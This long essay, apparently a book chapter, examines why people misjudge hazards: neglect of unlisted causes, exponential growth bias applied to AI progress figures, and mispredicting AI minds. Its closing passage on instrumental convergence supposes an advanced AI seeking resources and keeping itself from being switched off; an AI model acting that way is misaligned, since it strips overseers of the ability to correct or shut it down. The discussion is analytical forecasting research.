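The theory adds a rule about vague descriptions. Suppose A covers three possibilities, A1, A2 and A3, without naming them. Naming them, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to bring more evidence to mind, so

*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A1) + *s*(A2) + *s*(A3).

A hypothetical committee is discussing what might cause the first serious accident with a new AI system. The hazards on its list have a combined support of 7, and "other causes" has a support of 1, so the committee judges the probability of another cause to be 1 / (1 + 7), or 12.5%. Then one member asks what the other causes might be, and the committee thinks of three, each with a support of 0.8. Their combined support is 2.4, so the judged probability rises to 2.4 / (2.4 + 7), or about 26%, even though no one has learned anything new about the AI system.

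The car experiment shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Students who saw the full tree gave the starting system, the ignition, mischief and "other" a combined share 88% as large as the share for battery, fuel and engine. When those four were combined into the single line "other", their share was only 16% as large as the share for battery, fuel and engine. If support for battery, fuel and engine stayed the same, then by the formula the other causes lost more than four fifths of their support when they were no longer named separately.

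Tversky and Koehler found that the effect is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The students judged frequencies, since they estimated how many delays out of 100 each branch caused. People assessing risks often estimate probabilities, so they may neglect "other" even more than the students did.

Support theory describes how people judge, but it can't settle which judgment is correct. If the committee's three new causes are far-fetched, 12.5% may be closer to the truth than 26%. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience about burying nuclear waste in a salt bed. He goes through every way radioactivity could escape and explains why each is improbable. His listeners may leave more worried than they came, because they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong.

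When there are only two possibilities, the formula also makes the judged probabilities add up to exactly 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that people's answers sometimes add up to more and sometimes to less. The committee's 26% is therefore only a rough illustration. Fischhoff's team measured people's neglect of "other" directly, so that evidence doesn't depend on the formula.

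### A bomb and a hole in the sky

Volunteers in a laboratory have little reason to think hard about what a list leaves out, but specialists whose work depended on doing so have made the same kind of mistake.

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

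The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the designers had included this reaction in their calculations. More than half of the lithium was lithium-7, which they treated as practically inert. They assumed it would absorb a neutron and become lithium-8, which takes about a second to decay, far too long to affect the explosion. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The bomb therefore made much more tritium than the designers had allowed for, and the extra neutrons split more of its uranium.

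The unexpected yield and unfavourable winds spread radioactive fallout over inhabited islands, including Rongelap, and over the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. One crew member died that September. The designers could have calculated every reaction on their list perfectly and still been wrong about the yield by a factor of two and a half.

The Antarctic ozone hole is a milder case, since scientists had foreseen the danger but not where or how fast it would appear. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet radiation. Models of the time predicted a gradual worldwide loss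 over many decades.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over one of their stations had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. Models of ozone loss at the time covered only reactions between gases. But thin clouds form in the stratosphere during the Antarctic winter, and reactions on the surfaces of their particles convert chlorine from fairly harmless compounds into forms that attack ozone once the sun returns in spring.

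A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values. Its software marked them as probable errors because they were lower than its programmers thought plausible, and NASA's scientists were still checking them when the British paper came out. Like the residents of LaFollette, the programmers had relied on past experience to judge what could happen.

Even so, the incomplete warning was useful. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans, and diplomats had agreed on a framework treaty shortly before Farman's paper appeared. Two years after the paper, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set limits on CFCs. Castle Bravo's designers couldn't correct their omission in time, because they learned about the missing reaction from the explosion itself. How much an omission matters therefore depends partly on whether people have time to correct it.

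### What the missing entry does to a calculation

For decades, nuclear engineers have had to consider that their lists of possible failures may be incomplete. At the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama, the cables for the reactor's safety systems ran too close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. This was a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent systems at once. Someone who assesses each system separately can easily overlook this kind of failure.

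John Holdren, a critic of nuclear risk estimates, argued in 1976 that such oversights make very small accident probabilities meaningless. The chance that the analysis contains a serious error is simply much larger than the chance of an accident that the analysis produces. An invented example shows why. Suppose that a safety study puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million per year. There is a 1% chance that the study has missed an important cause, and if it has, the real risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then

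0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the list is incomplete. Halving the risk of every hazard on the list would hardly change the total.

Holdren's argument shows that people can, in principle, allow for a danger they haven't thought of. But the 1% and the one in a thousand are guesses about the contents of the "other" line, which the students and mechanics misjudged.

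### A complete-looking list of AI hazards

People have long imagined that superintelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. Good wrote about self-improving machines in 1965, and Hawking warned millions of people about them. People are more likely to fail as the ozone researchers did, by naming the danger but missing how it would come about. Specialists have already seen AI behaviour that they hadn't listed as a possibility.

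Davies and Roy-Stang expect developers of more ordinary AI systems to concentrate on the harms that come to mind first. A team that sees a few obvious problems before a launch may set its safety goals around them and never look for others. Davies and Roy-Stang infer this from the psychology of availability and report no experiment on AI developers, but the effect is plausible.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to sort referral letters by urgency. Its safety team draws up a risk register, a table that lists each hazard with its likelihood, a remedy and a person in charge. The team thinks of leaked records, power cuts, unfair treatment of patients whose doctors write poor English, and misread letters. To catch misread letters, it pays a second company to check every decision with a different product. It adds a line for "other" with a likelihood of 2%. An auditor finds no blank spaces and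 approves the register.

However, both companies have built their products on the same language model, which misclassifies one unusual description of chest pain as indigestion. Whenever a letter contains that description, both products mark it as routine. The hospital sees that the two systems almost always agree and concludes that the check is working. The team could have spent another month refining the likelihoods on its register without finding the problem, because the register has no entry for a fault shared by both products.

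## Extrapolating fast growth

After identifying a hazard, people still have to judge how soon it will arrive and how large it will be. This is hardest when growth is exponential, meaning that a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Something that doubles every year grows from 1 to 2 in the first year and from 512 to 1,024 in the tenth. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate such quantities exponential growth bias. People with this bias will think a fast-growing hazard is further away than it is, even when they have the right figures.

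### A pollution index

Most research on the bias goes back to *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria. They showed volunteers a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is roughly 2.72 times the one before. If that continues, the index reaches about 22,026, which Wagenaar and Sagaria treated as the correct answer. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the volunteers gave less than half that number, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

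Wagenaar and Sagaria summed up the answers in a formula. If a quantity follows *y* = e^(*bx*), where *x* is the number of years, *b* is the growth rate and e is about 2.718, it multiplies by e^*b* each year. People answer as if it multiplied by *α*e^(*βb*) instead.

- *β* is the share of the growth rate that a person takes into account. It would be 1 for someone who judged growth correctly. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put it at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs.
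- *α* is a person's general willingness to name large numbers. It is usually 1 or slightly more.

In the pollution series, *b* is 1. Someone with an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.2 multiplies the pollution figure by about 1.22 each year and predicts a final value of about 400. That is lower than the 613 they would get by extending a straight line through the last two numbers, even though people with this bias are often said to think in straight lines.

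People could also go wrong by losing count of the years. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) tested this in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* by having some volunteers work out the series one year at a time. They found that these volunteers used the same multiplier at every step. The volunteers seem to have followed the right kind of rule, but with too small a multiplier.

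### What critics dispute

Nobody had told the volunteers that the index grew exponentially, and five numbers don't determine how a series continues. The simplest polynomial that passes through all five (a curve built from powers of *x*, such as *x*² and *x*³) reaches 4,353 in the tenth year. That is less than a fifth of the normative value, but someone who gave this answer would not have misread the data. In 1977 G. V. Jones suggested that people do extend such series by fitting fairly simple polynomials.

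Wagenaar and Timmers tested Jones's idea by showing 128 psychology students the same curves with three, five or seven numbers filled in. A polynomial that has to pass through more points needs higher powers of *x*, so it climbs faster afterwards. If Jones was right, students who saw more numbers should have given higher answers. Instead, their answers were lower, and students who saw three numbers answered about three times as high as those who saw seven. Polynomials could account for the answers of students who saw three numbers, but not of those who saw five or seven.

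Wagenaar and Timmers thought that people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when more numbers are shown in between. If people judge AI progress the same way, someone who hears about every new model may expect slower progress than someone who compares two models released three years apart. This is a guess, because the students Wagenaar and Timmers tested saw only columns of figures.

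Critics also object to the threshold of one half, because small errors compound. A volunteer who multiplies by 2.37 each year instead of 2.72 is only 13% too low each time but ends up with half the right answer after five years. Saying that 90% of people fell below half may therefore make their grasp of growth sound worse than it was.

This objection doesn't cover the two-thirds who answered below a tenth of the correct value. To answer that low, a person has to multiply the index by less than 1.72 a year, which is 37% too low, after seeing it more than double every time. These answers are also about half of what the polynomial gives, or lower. A cruder curve would explain them, but it wouldn't fit all five numbers on the page. The experiments still show that most people who guess quickly continue a steep series much too slowly. The researchers wanted intuitive answers, so they didn't test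 how people would do with a pencil and ten minutes. In their 1977 experiment, Timmers and Wagenaar allowed 30 seconds for each problem and told students not to use formal mathematics.

### The same growth turned upside down

Population growth can be described as more people per square mile or as fewer square miles per person. Timmers and Wagenaar described it the second way, giving 35 students in Utrecht series of falling numbers. For example, in the series 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097, 403, the correct value five years later is 3. A quarter of the students who predicted a value got it about right. The median student's *β* was between 0.54 and 0.65, about three times the usual figure for rising numbers.

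Other students were asked when the series would reach a certain level. The right answer was always 1980, and a student three-quarters of the way down the ranking still said 1980 or 1982. This matters for hazards because people often need to know when something will happen rather than how large it will be in a given year.

Part of the improvement arises because a falling series can't go below zero. The answer has to lie between zero and the last number shown, which leaves less room for a large mistake. But linear extrapolation can't explain the result, because a straight line through 1,097 and 403 drops below zero within a year, and the students didn't exaggerate the fall like that.

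The large improvement from inverting the series fits a general bias better than an evolutionary mismatch. People look at the differences between numbers when they should look at the ratios, and some ways of presenting the numbers make this less harmful. If evolution had left people unable to grasp exponential growth, inverting the series shouldn't help them this much.

A chart's scale can affect how well people predict growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers judged 20 figures each during the coronavirus epidemic. They underestimated growth most when the chart had an ordinary scale and the epidemic was well advanced. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up multiplies the value by the same amount, their predictions of growth were close to correct. However, *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports that people overestimated growth on a logarithmic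 scale and misread its small tick marks as evenly spaced. On an ordinary scale they read values well, but around 40% chose the wrong answer when comparing how curves would grow. Charts of AI progress use both scales, so two readers could form opposite impressions of the same data.

### Coronavirus

The coronavirus epidemic let psychologists study how people judge the growth of a hazard they care about. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a study in which Americans guessed the total number of cases on each of five days, from 17 to 21 March 2020. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

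All five days were already in the past, so that figure doesn't measure foresight, though newspapers could easily report it that way. Some participants may not have followed the news, and cautious guessing would then flatten the line, as it did people's estimates of causes of death. Conservatives understated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus. Such differences probably come from what people have heard and whom they trust.

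Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, ran a better test of extrapolation. They told Swiss university students from outside mathematics, science and engineering that a country had 974 cases of a disease, and asked how many it would have in 30 days. They gave one group of 116 students the daily growth rate and another group of 111 the time it took for cases to double. Apart from rounding, both described the same growth.

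| What the students heard | Correct answer | Median answer | Share of answers too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases grow by 9% a day | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Cases double every 8 days | about 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |
| Cases grow by 26% a day | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Cases double every 3 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |

These students knew the rule, so reasonably fitting a different curve can't explain their answers. If their errors were random, about half the students would answer too low, so 65% is a moderate lean toward underestimation and 41% is no sign of it. But for growth of 26% a day, the median answer is too low by a factor of more than 60.

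These results also show that the 1975 formula is rough. If *α* is 1, the median answer corresponds to a *β* of 0.63 at 9% a day and 0.39 at 26%. Both are well above 0.2, and they differ from each other, so *β* isn't a fixed property of the human mind. Taken literally, the formula also predicts errors over a single day, when there is nothing to compound. Someone with a *β* of 0.2 would expect cases growing by 9% a day to rise by less than 2% tomorrow. A rival formula from the economists Levy and Tasoff avoids this by treating people's beliefs as a weighted average of the exponential curve and a straight line.

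Students also estimated how many cases the country would avoid if it slowed growth from 26% to 9% a day. The correct answer is about 985,000, and most gave far lower estimates. According to *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, which covers the same experiment, this error was larger than their other mistakes would predict. Among students who answered this question first, 66% of those given growth rates and 76% of those given doubling times put the benefit below the difference between their own two later answers. People may therefore undervalue a measure that slows a hazard, even after they accept that the hazard is growing.

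### Knowing about the bias

At the end of the experiment, Schonger and Sele asked the students how they thought the others had done. In the group that heard growth rates, 83% thought most participants had answered too low, and in the other group 91% did. The students had also spent weeks hearing about exponential growth in the news, but most of them still underestimated the faster epidemic. Because the question was about other people, a student could recognise the bias in general and still believe she had avoided it.

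People also seem to be poor judges of when they need help. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, offered participants help with the arithmetic and found that the amount they would pay for it was barely related to how much it helped them.

A timely reminder can help more than general knowledge. In a second study, Lammers and colleagues told half of their participants that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. This partly corrected their estimates, and they also supported social distancing more strongly, but the study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the doubling time. In a third study, everyone received the doubling time, but some participants had to make four intermediate estimates before estimating the number of cases 15 days ahead. Their final estimates were 173% higher than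 those of people who estimated only the final number. Giving people doubling times may therefore help, though the students who were told that cases doubled every three days still gave a median estimate of only about a quarter of the correct number.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. In three experiments reported in *Exponential growth estimations and cognitive biases*, with 2,836 participants in total, people estimated exponential growth differently depending on whether the numbers described infections or recoveries. If the topic affects estimates even when the mathematics is the same, results about a frightening disease may not hold for software that people find useful.

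### The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes a measure of AI progress that has grown roughly exponentially. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a 60-minute horizon may take only a few minutes to do a task that takes people an hour.

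METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) includes these three models:

- GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023: 3.5 minutes
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025: 60 minutes
- Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025: 320 minutes

Suppose someone in February 2025 knows only the first two figures and wants to predict the third. The horizon has grown by 56.5 minutes in 713 days, and Opus 4.5 will come out 273 days later. If growth is linear, the horizon will gain another 56.5 × 273 / 713 ≈ 22 minutes and reach about 82 minutes.

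If the horizon instead grows exponentially, its 17-fold increase means it has doubled about every 174 days. In 273 days it would double about 1.57 times, reaching 60 × 2^1.57, or about 178 minutes. Someone who accounts for only a fifth of the growth rate, like the typical volunteer in 1975, would predict about 75 minutes.

A straight-line extrapolation gives about a quarter of the actual figure. Assuming a constant doubling time gives only a little over half, because progress had sped up. METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Even a person without exponential growth bias could therefore have underestimated the growth.

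The two methods differ even more on timing. If the horizon grows in a straight line from February 2025, it will take about 81 years to reach 40 hours, a normal working week. If it keeps doubling at a constant rate, it will take about two and a half years. Neither is a serious forecast, but a government that expected to have 81 years would have no reason to prepare, and it would have to start almost at once if it expected to have two and a half.

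The example shows how large the error can be, but it isn't evidence that anyone made it. It uses three models from a longer table, and other choices would give different gaps. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) later corrected the method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would bring the figure for Opus 4.5 down to 256 minutes, still about three times the straight-line prediction.

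The limits of the tasks matter more. Software tasks with a clear test of success may be easier for AI than work that depends on colleagues or judgment, and few employers would accept an assistant that fails half the time. METR also has few long tasks, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. Finally, the time horizon gives some indication of how much work an AI agent could do without supervision. A longer horizon isn't a harm in itself, and people would still have to judge its consequences.

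### When growth levels off

Outside the laboratory, people who tend to underestimate exponential growth may often make better predictions than people who extend a steep trend unchanged, because almost nothing grows exponentially for long. Bacteria run out of food, and epidemics run out of people to infect. Schonger and Sele accept that most or all of the processes they list have a limit of this kind, and that a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens, may describe them better in the long run.

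The United States, for example, had about 200,000 recorded coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, there would have been 6.4 million by the middle of April, but the recorded number was somewhat over 600,000. A participant who ignored what psychologists told her about doubling could have made a better forecast than one who applied it, so the higher estimates in the third study by Lammers and colleagues weren't necessarily more accurate. Experimenters usually keep people from allowing for a slowdown by telling them to assume that nothing will interrupt the trend, but people forecasting real events have no such assurance.

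But the cases levelled off partly because people stayed at home, many of them because they had heard where the trend was heading. That kind of levelling-off is therefore not a reason to do nothing.

Shading a trend downwards also fails when the harm comes well before the limit. Suppose duckweed covers 1 square metre of a 1,000-square-metre pond and at first doubles every week. The owner's pump will clog when the weed covers 200 square metres. The pond is finite, so the growth is logistic:

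area after *t* weeks = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−*t*)).

After five weeks the weed covers 31 square metres, close to the 32 it would cover if it doubled every week. After eight weeks it covers 204 and the pump clogs. After twelve it covers 804, far below the 4,096 that weekly doubling would give. An owner who expected the weed to level off would be right, but the pump would clog first. If she had instead expected the weed to spread by one square metre each week, she would have thought she had almost four years before the pump clogged.

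Nobody knows where the limit lies for AI, or whether it is close. Electricity, chips, money and training data could all slow progress, but the early part of a logistic curve looks almost the same whether the ceiling is near or far away, so past figures alone can't show which it is. In February 2025, someone who lowered the 178-minute prediction because trends usually flatten would have ended up further from the 320 minutes that METR measured. If METR's figures stop rising somewhere above 16 hours, AI may have reached a limit, or METR may have run out of tasks long enough to test it.

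## Predicting a mind unlike a human one

Someone who correctly forecasts when an AI system will be able to do a month's work still has to predict what it will do with that ability. That prediction can fail for two separate reasons. The system may be so unlike people that they mispredict it by assuming it is like them, as they might with a wasp, even though a wasp is no cleverer than they are. It may also be cleverer than they are, like a chess grandmaster, whose next move few people could predict even though she thinks much as they do.

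### Using oneself as the model

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human characteristics, motives or feelings to things that aren't human. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three causes to explain why people do this more at some times than at others.

1. *Knowledge that comes to mind.* People know more about human beings than about any other agent, so they use that knowledge first, especially when a thing resembles a person.
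2. *A wish to understand.* People want to explain and predict what happens around them, and a human motive is a ready explanation.
3. *A wish for company.* People who lack social connection are more likely to see human qualities in other things.

All three of the theory's reasons for treating something as human apply to an AI assistant. It writes fluent sentences in the first person, few people understand how it works, and it is available at any hour. A few human-like features may be enough, since Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* reports that eyes or a voice can make people think of an object as human. But the theory only covers when people treat something as human. They could do so and still predict its behavior well, so the claim that they predict it badly needs separate evidence.

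Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested the common assumption that whatever is hard for people is hard for AI. They gave 414 school maths problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the people 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard. Participants who had to predict its results still expected it to do worse on those problems, though they relied on how hard people found a problem only about half as much as participants who were predicting another person. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, which is a reasonable way to judge a person but misled them about ChatGPT.

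In a further experiment, 117 participants handed 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and saw each result. People got 78% right on one set of problems but only 23% on the other, while the AI got 66% on both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the second set. Of the participants whose AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 34% ended up giving it every problem, compared with 15% of those whose AI was a plain "black box". If removing a name and a typing effect makes a mistake about half as common, the mistake depends heavily on design and can't be a fixed property of the brain.

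The same habit can make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. A person could more easily make the first mistake. Of the parents who saw the more human kind of mistake, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind.

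### From one good answer to the next

People often decide what to use a language model for after seeing a few of its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form a general opinion of a model from those answers. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then change their estimates. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

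For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimates of whether the other would be answered correctly. When their estimates did change, they followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict fairly well, but the pattern often misled people. For example, after Llama-2 70B correctly tracked the positions of players in a football team through a series of swaps, people became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed.

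To measure how much such mistakes matter, Vafa and colleagues gave each judgment a score:

score = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the person's confidence that it will, and *α* is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. The person should use the model only when *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). This threshold is 50% if *α* is 1, and 99% if *α* is 99, a value she might choose for medical advice.

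At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best average score of eight models, at 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues concluded that where errors are costly, a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it. They illustrated this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, so its user gives it only arithmetic and gets no mistakes. The other can also do advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Its user sees it succeed at advanced calculus, trusts it with elementary calculus, and gets mistakes.

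The mechanism is plausible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. When *α* is 99, nearly all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so the score mostly measures how much people doubted the model on those questions. They doubted GPT-4 only about one percentage point less than Alpaca. The score also adjusts for how often each model is right, which removes GPT-4's main advantage of making fewer mistakes. And the confidence figures are BERT's estimates of what people would have thought. On questions the models got wrong, people's estimated confidence was around 60% for strong and weak models alike, which is the more striking result.

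### Newer models and experienced users

Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and people have since had years of practice. But practice may not help much with predicting what an AI will choose, and for most hazards its choices matter more than whether it can solve a maths problem. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make choices about money and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. One task was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down, although both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

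| Decision | What participants chose | What they predicted for GPT-4o | What GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens staked on a risky bet, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. No simple correction would have fixed the predictions. For example, assuming that the AI was more selfish than people would have improved them on the prisoner's dilemma but worsened them on the gift to a stranger.

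Participants' predictions also leaned towards their own choices, and those who used AI more were no more accurate. Another 300 people, asked to predict what other participants would choose, leaned towards their own choices about as much but were much more accurate. People resemble each other, so their own choices are usually a good guide to what others will choose. The researchers had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first, and they accept that newer models may come closer to what people expect.

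Users also judge answers by their style. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants how likely a model's answer was to be correct, given its explanation. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. But the choice of questions can't explain why longer explanations made participants more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

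Some research suggests that the human analogy is better than these experiments imply. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem could mislead people and language models in the same way. Both could say when a bowl of soup would get warmer, but did badly when it was standing on a table and would get colder. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) categorized wrong answers to a set of puzzles and found that models and people made a similar mix of errors.

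How difficult people find a question only partly predicts how difficult a model will find it. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which every human judgment was wrong, and the researchers couldn't find a single reason why. Models can also fail questions that most people answer correctly. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people correctly answered with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

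Specialists have trouble too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), language processing researchers guessed which idea in each of 45 pairs of research ideas had worked better. The majority vote of five specialists was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. However, 45 pairs is a small sample, and choosing between research ideas isn't the same as predicting what a finished system will do. Some abilities also appear abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models suddenly did much better when told to work step by step, but notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

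These mistakes don't require an evolutionary explanation, because a lack of information would cause many of them in any observer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that a model can be right about one question and confidently wrong about a similar one, and that users can't see in advance where it will fail. Language models have no evolutionary past, yet they can be overconfident too. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 coding tasks it would solve. The models may have picked up this overconfidence from human writing.

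Data can make up for some of the difficulty of predicting a mind unlike a human one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites a finding that people did only slightly better than chance at predicting GPT-4's performance. It also describes programs that learn from a model's past results to predict fairly accurately which new questions it will get right. Such data is most useful when a system is strange but no smarter than the people studying it.

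### Why a better player is unpredictable

In the 1960s the novelist Vernor Vinge proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can make a character stronger or richer than he is, but can't work out the thoughts of one who is much cleverer. Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that forecasters will face the same problem once machines surpass human intelligence.

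Yudkowsky and others later made the argument more precise by using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website about AI safety, presents the reasoning, which has five steps:

1. Deep Blue plays chess better than you do.
2. Suppose you could predict its move in every position.
3. Whenever you reached one of those positions yourself, you could play the move you predicted.
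4. You would then play as well as Deep Blue, which contradicts step 1.
5. So there are positions in which you can't predict its move.

A comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* correctly objects that someone could, in principle, work out every move Deep Blue makes by following its program on paper. But that person would be using Deep Blue's program, not her own understanding of chess, and would need far longer than a game lasts. The original argument therefore applies to people who predict by their own thinking. A company can partly avoid this limit by running a copy of an AI system in a test and watching what it does, if the test is similar enough to the real situation.

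The conclusion is also only that some moves are unpredictable, not that most are. When Deep Blue can safely take an undefended queen, a beginner can often guess that it will. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, an ordinary player can learn to play perfectly, so no opponent can be unpredictably better.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, which acknowledges funding from Musk among others, extends the argument to superintelligence. He allows that people might still predict it better than chance, but concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI permanently impossible. That doesn't follow, because safety requires ruling out harmful outcomes, which people can sometimes do without knowing what the system will do. A chess novice can't predict a strong program's moves, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that she can be sure it won't reach out and upset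 the board.

### What a chess rating can predict

The Elo system, which chess players use to rank themselves, shows how an outcome can be predictable when the moves aren't. If player A has rating *Ra* and player B has rating *Rb*, A's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Suppose a club player rated 1600 meets a master rated 2400. The master's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−2)), or about 0.99. In a match of 100 games, she should score about 99 points. The club player can be nearly certain of losing while having little idea how, and anyone who knows the two ratings can make the same forecast without knowing the rules of chess.

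Arbital illustrates the difference between a random opponent and a clever one with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you write down how likely you think the chess computer Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks a move at random according to your probabilities, so you are equally uncertain about both opponents' next moves. But a move you thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, while from a clever opponent like Deep Blue it probably means the opponent has seen something you missed, which is usually bad for you.

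A chess program rated 1600 has no evolutionary history, but it would be no better than a club player at predicting a master's moves. This limit applies to any weaker predictor, even one with the same kind of brain. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people of the 10th century couldn't have contained those of the 20th, although the two were biologically the same. A medieval king with excellent judgment couldn't have prepared for an air raid. The weapons beyond human understanding that Hawking warned about would put everyone in the king's position.

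Chess is a favourable case, however. The forecast of 99 points depends on ratings, which come from the results of earlier games, and superintelligence has no such record against humanity. Chess also leaves little to chance. AI Impacts, a research group, uses pinball to show why that matters. Each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 244 million times, to a couple of centimetres, which is as large as the disks the ball bounces off, so no mind could predict the thirteenth bounce. Where events depend on processes like this, greater intelligence gives less of an advantage, and it is no longer safe to predict that the cleverer side will win.

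### Predictions from instrumental goals

People, unlike insects, can reason about goals in general. This weakens an idea that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed in an online debate, that a superhuman mind would be to people as people are to insects, so trying to understand it would be hopeless. People can also rule out some futures. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that the laws of physics make some of them impossible however clever anyone becomes.

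The best-known general prediction about superintelligence is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. A system trying to cure malaria and a system trying to prove theorems could both get further with more computers, and neither could make progress after being switched off. If this is right, people can expect an advanced system to gain resources and keep itself running even if they don't know its goal. Arbital compares this to finding an alien machine. An engineer could tell from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that it was moving energy efficiently, without knowing what the machine was for.

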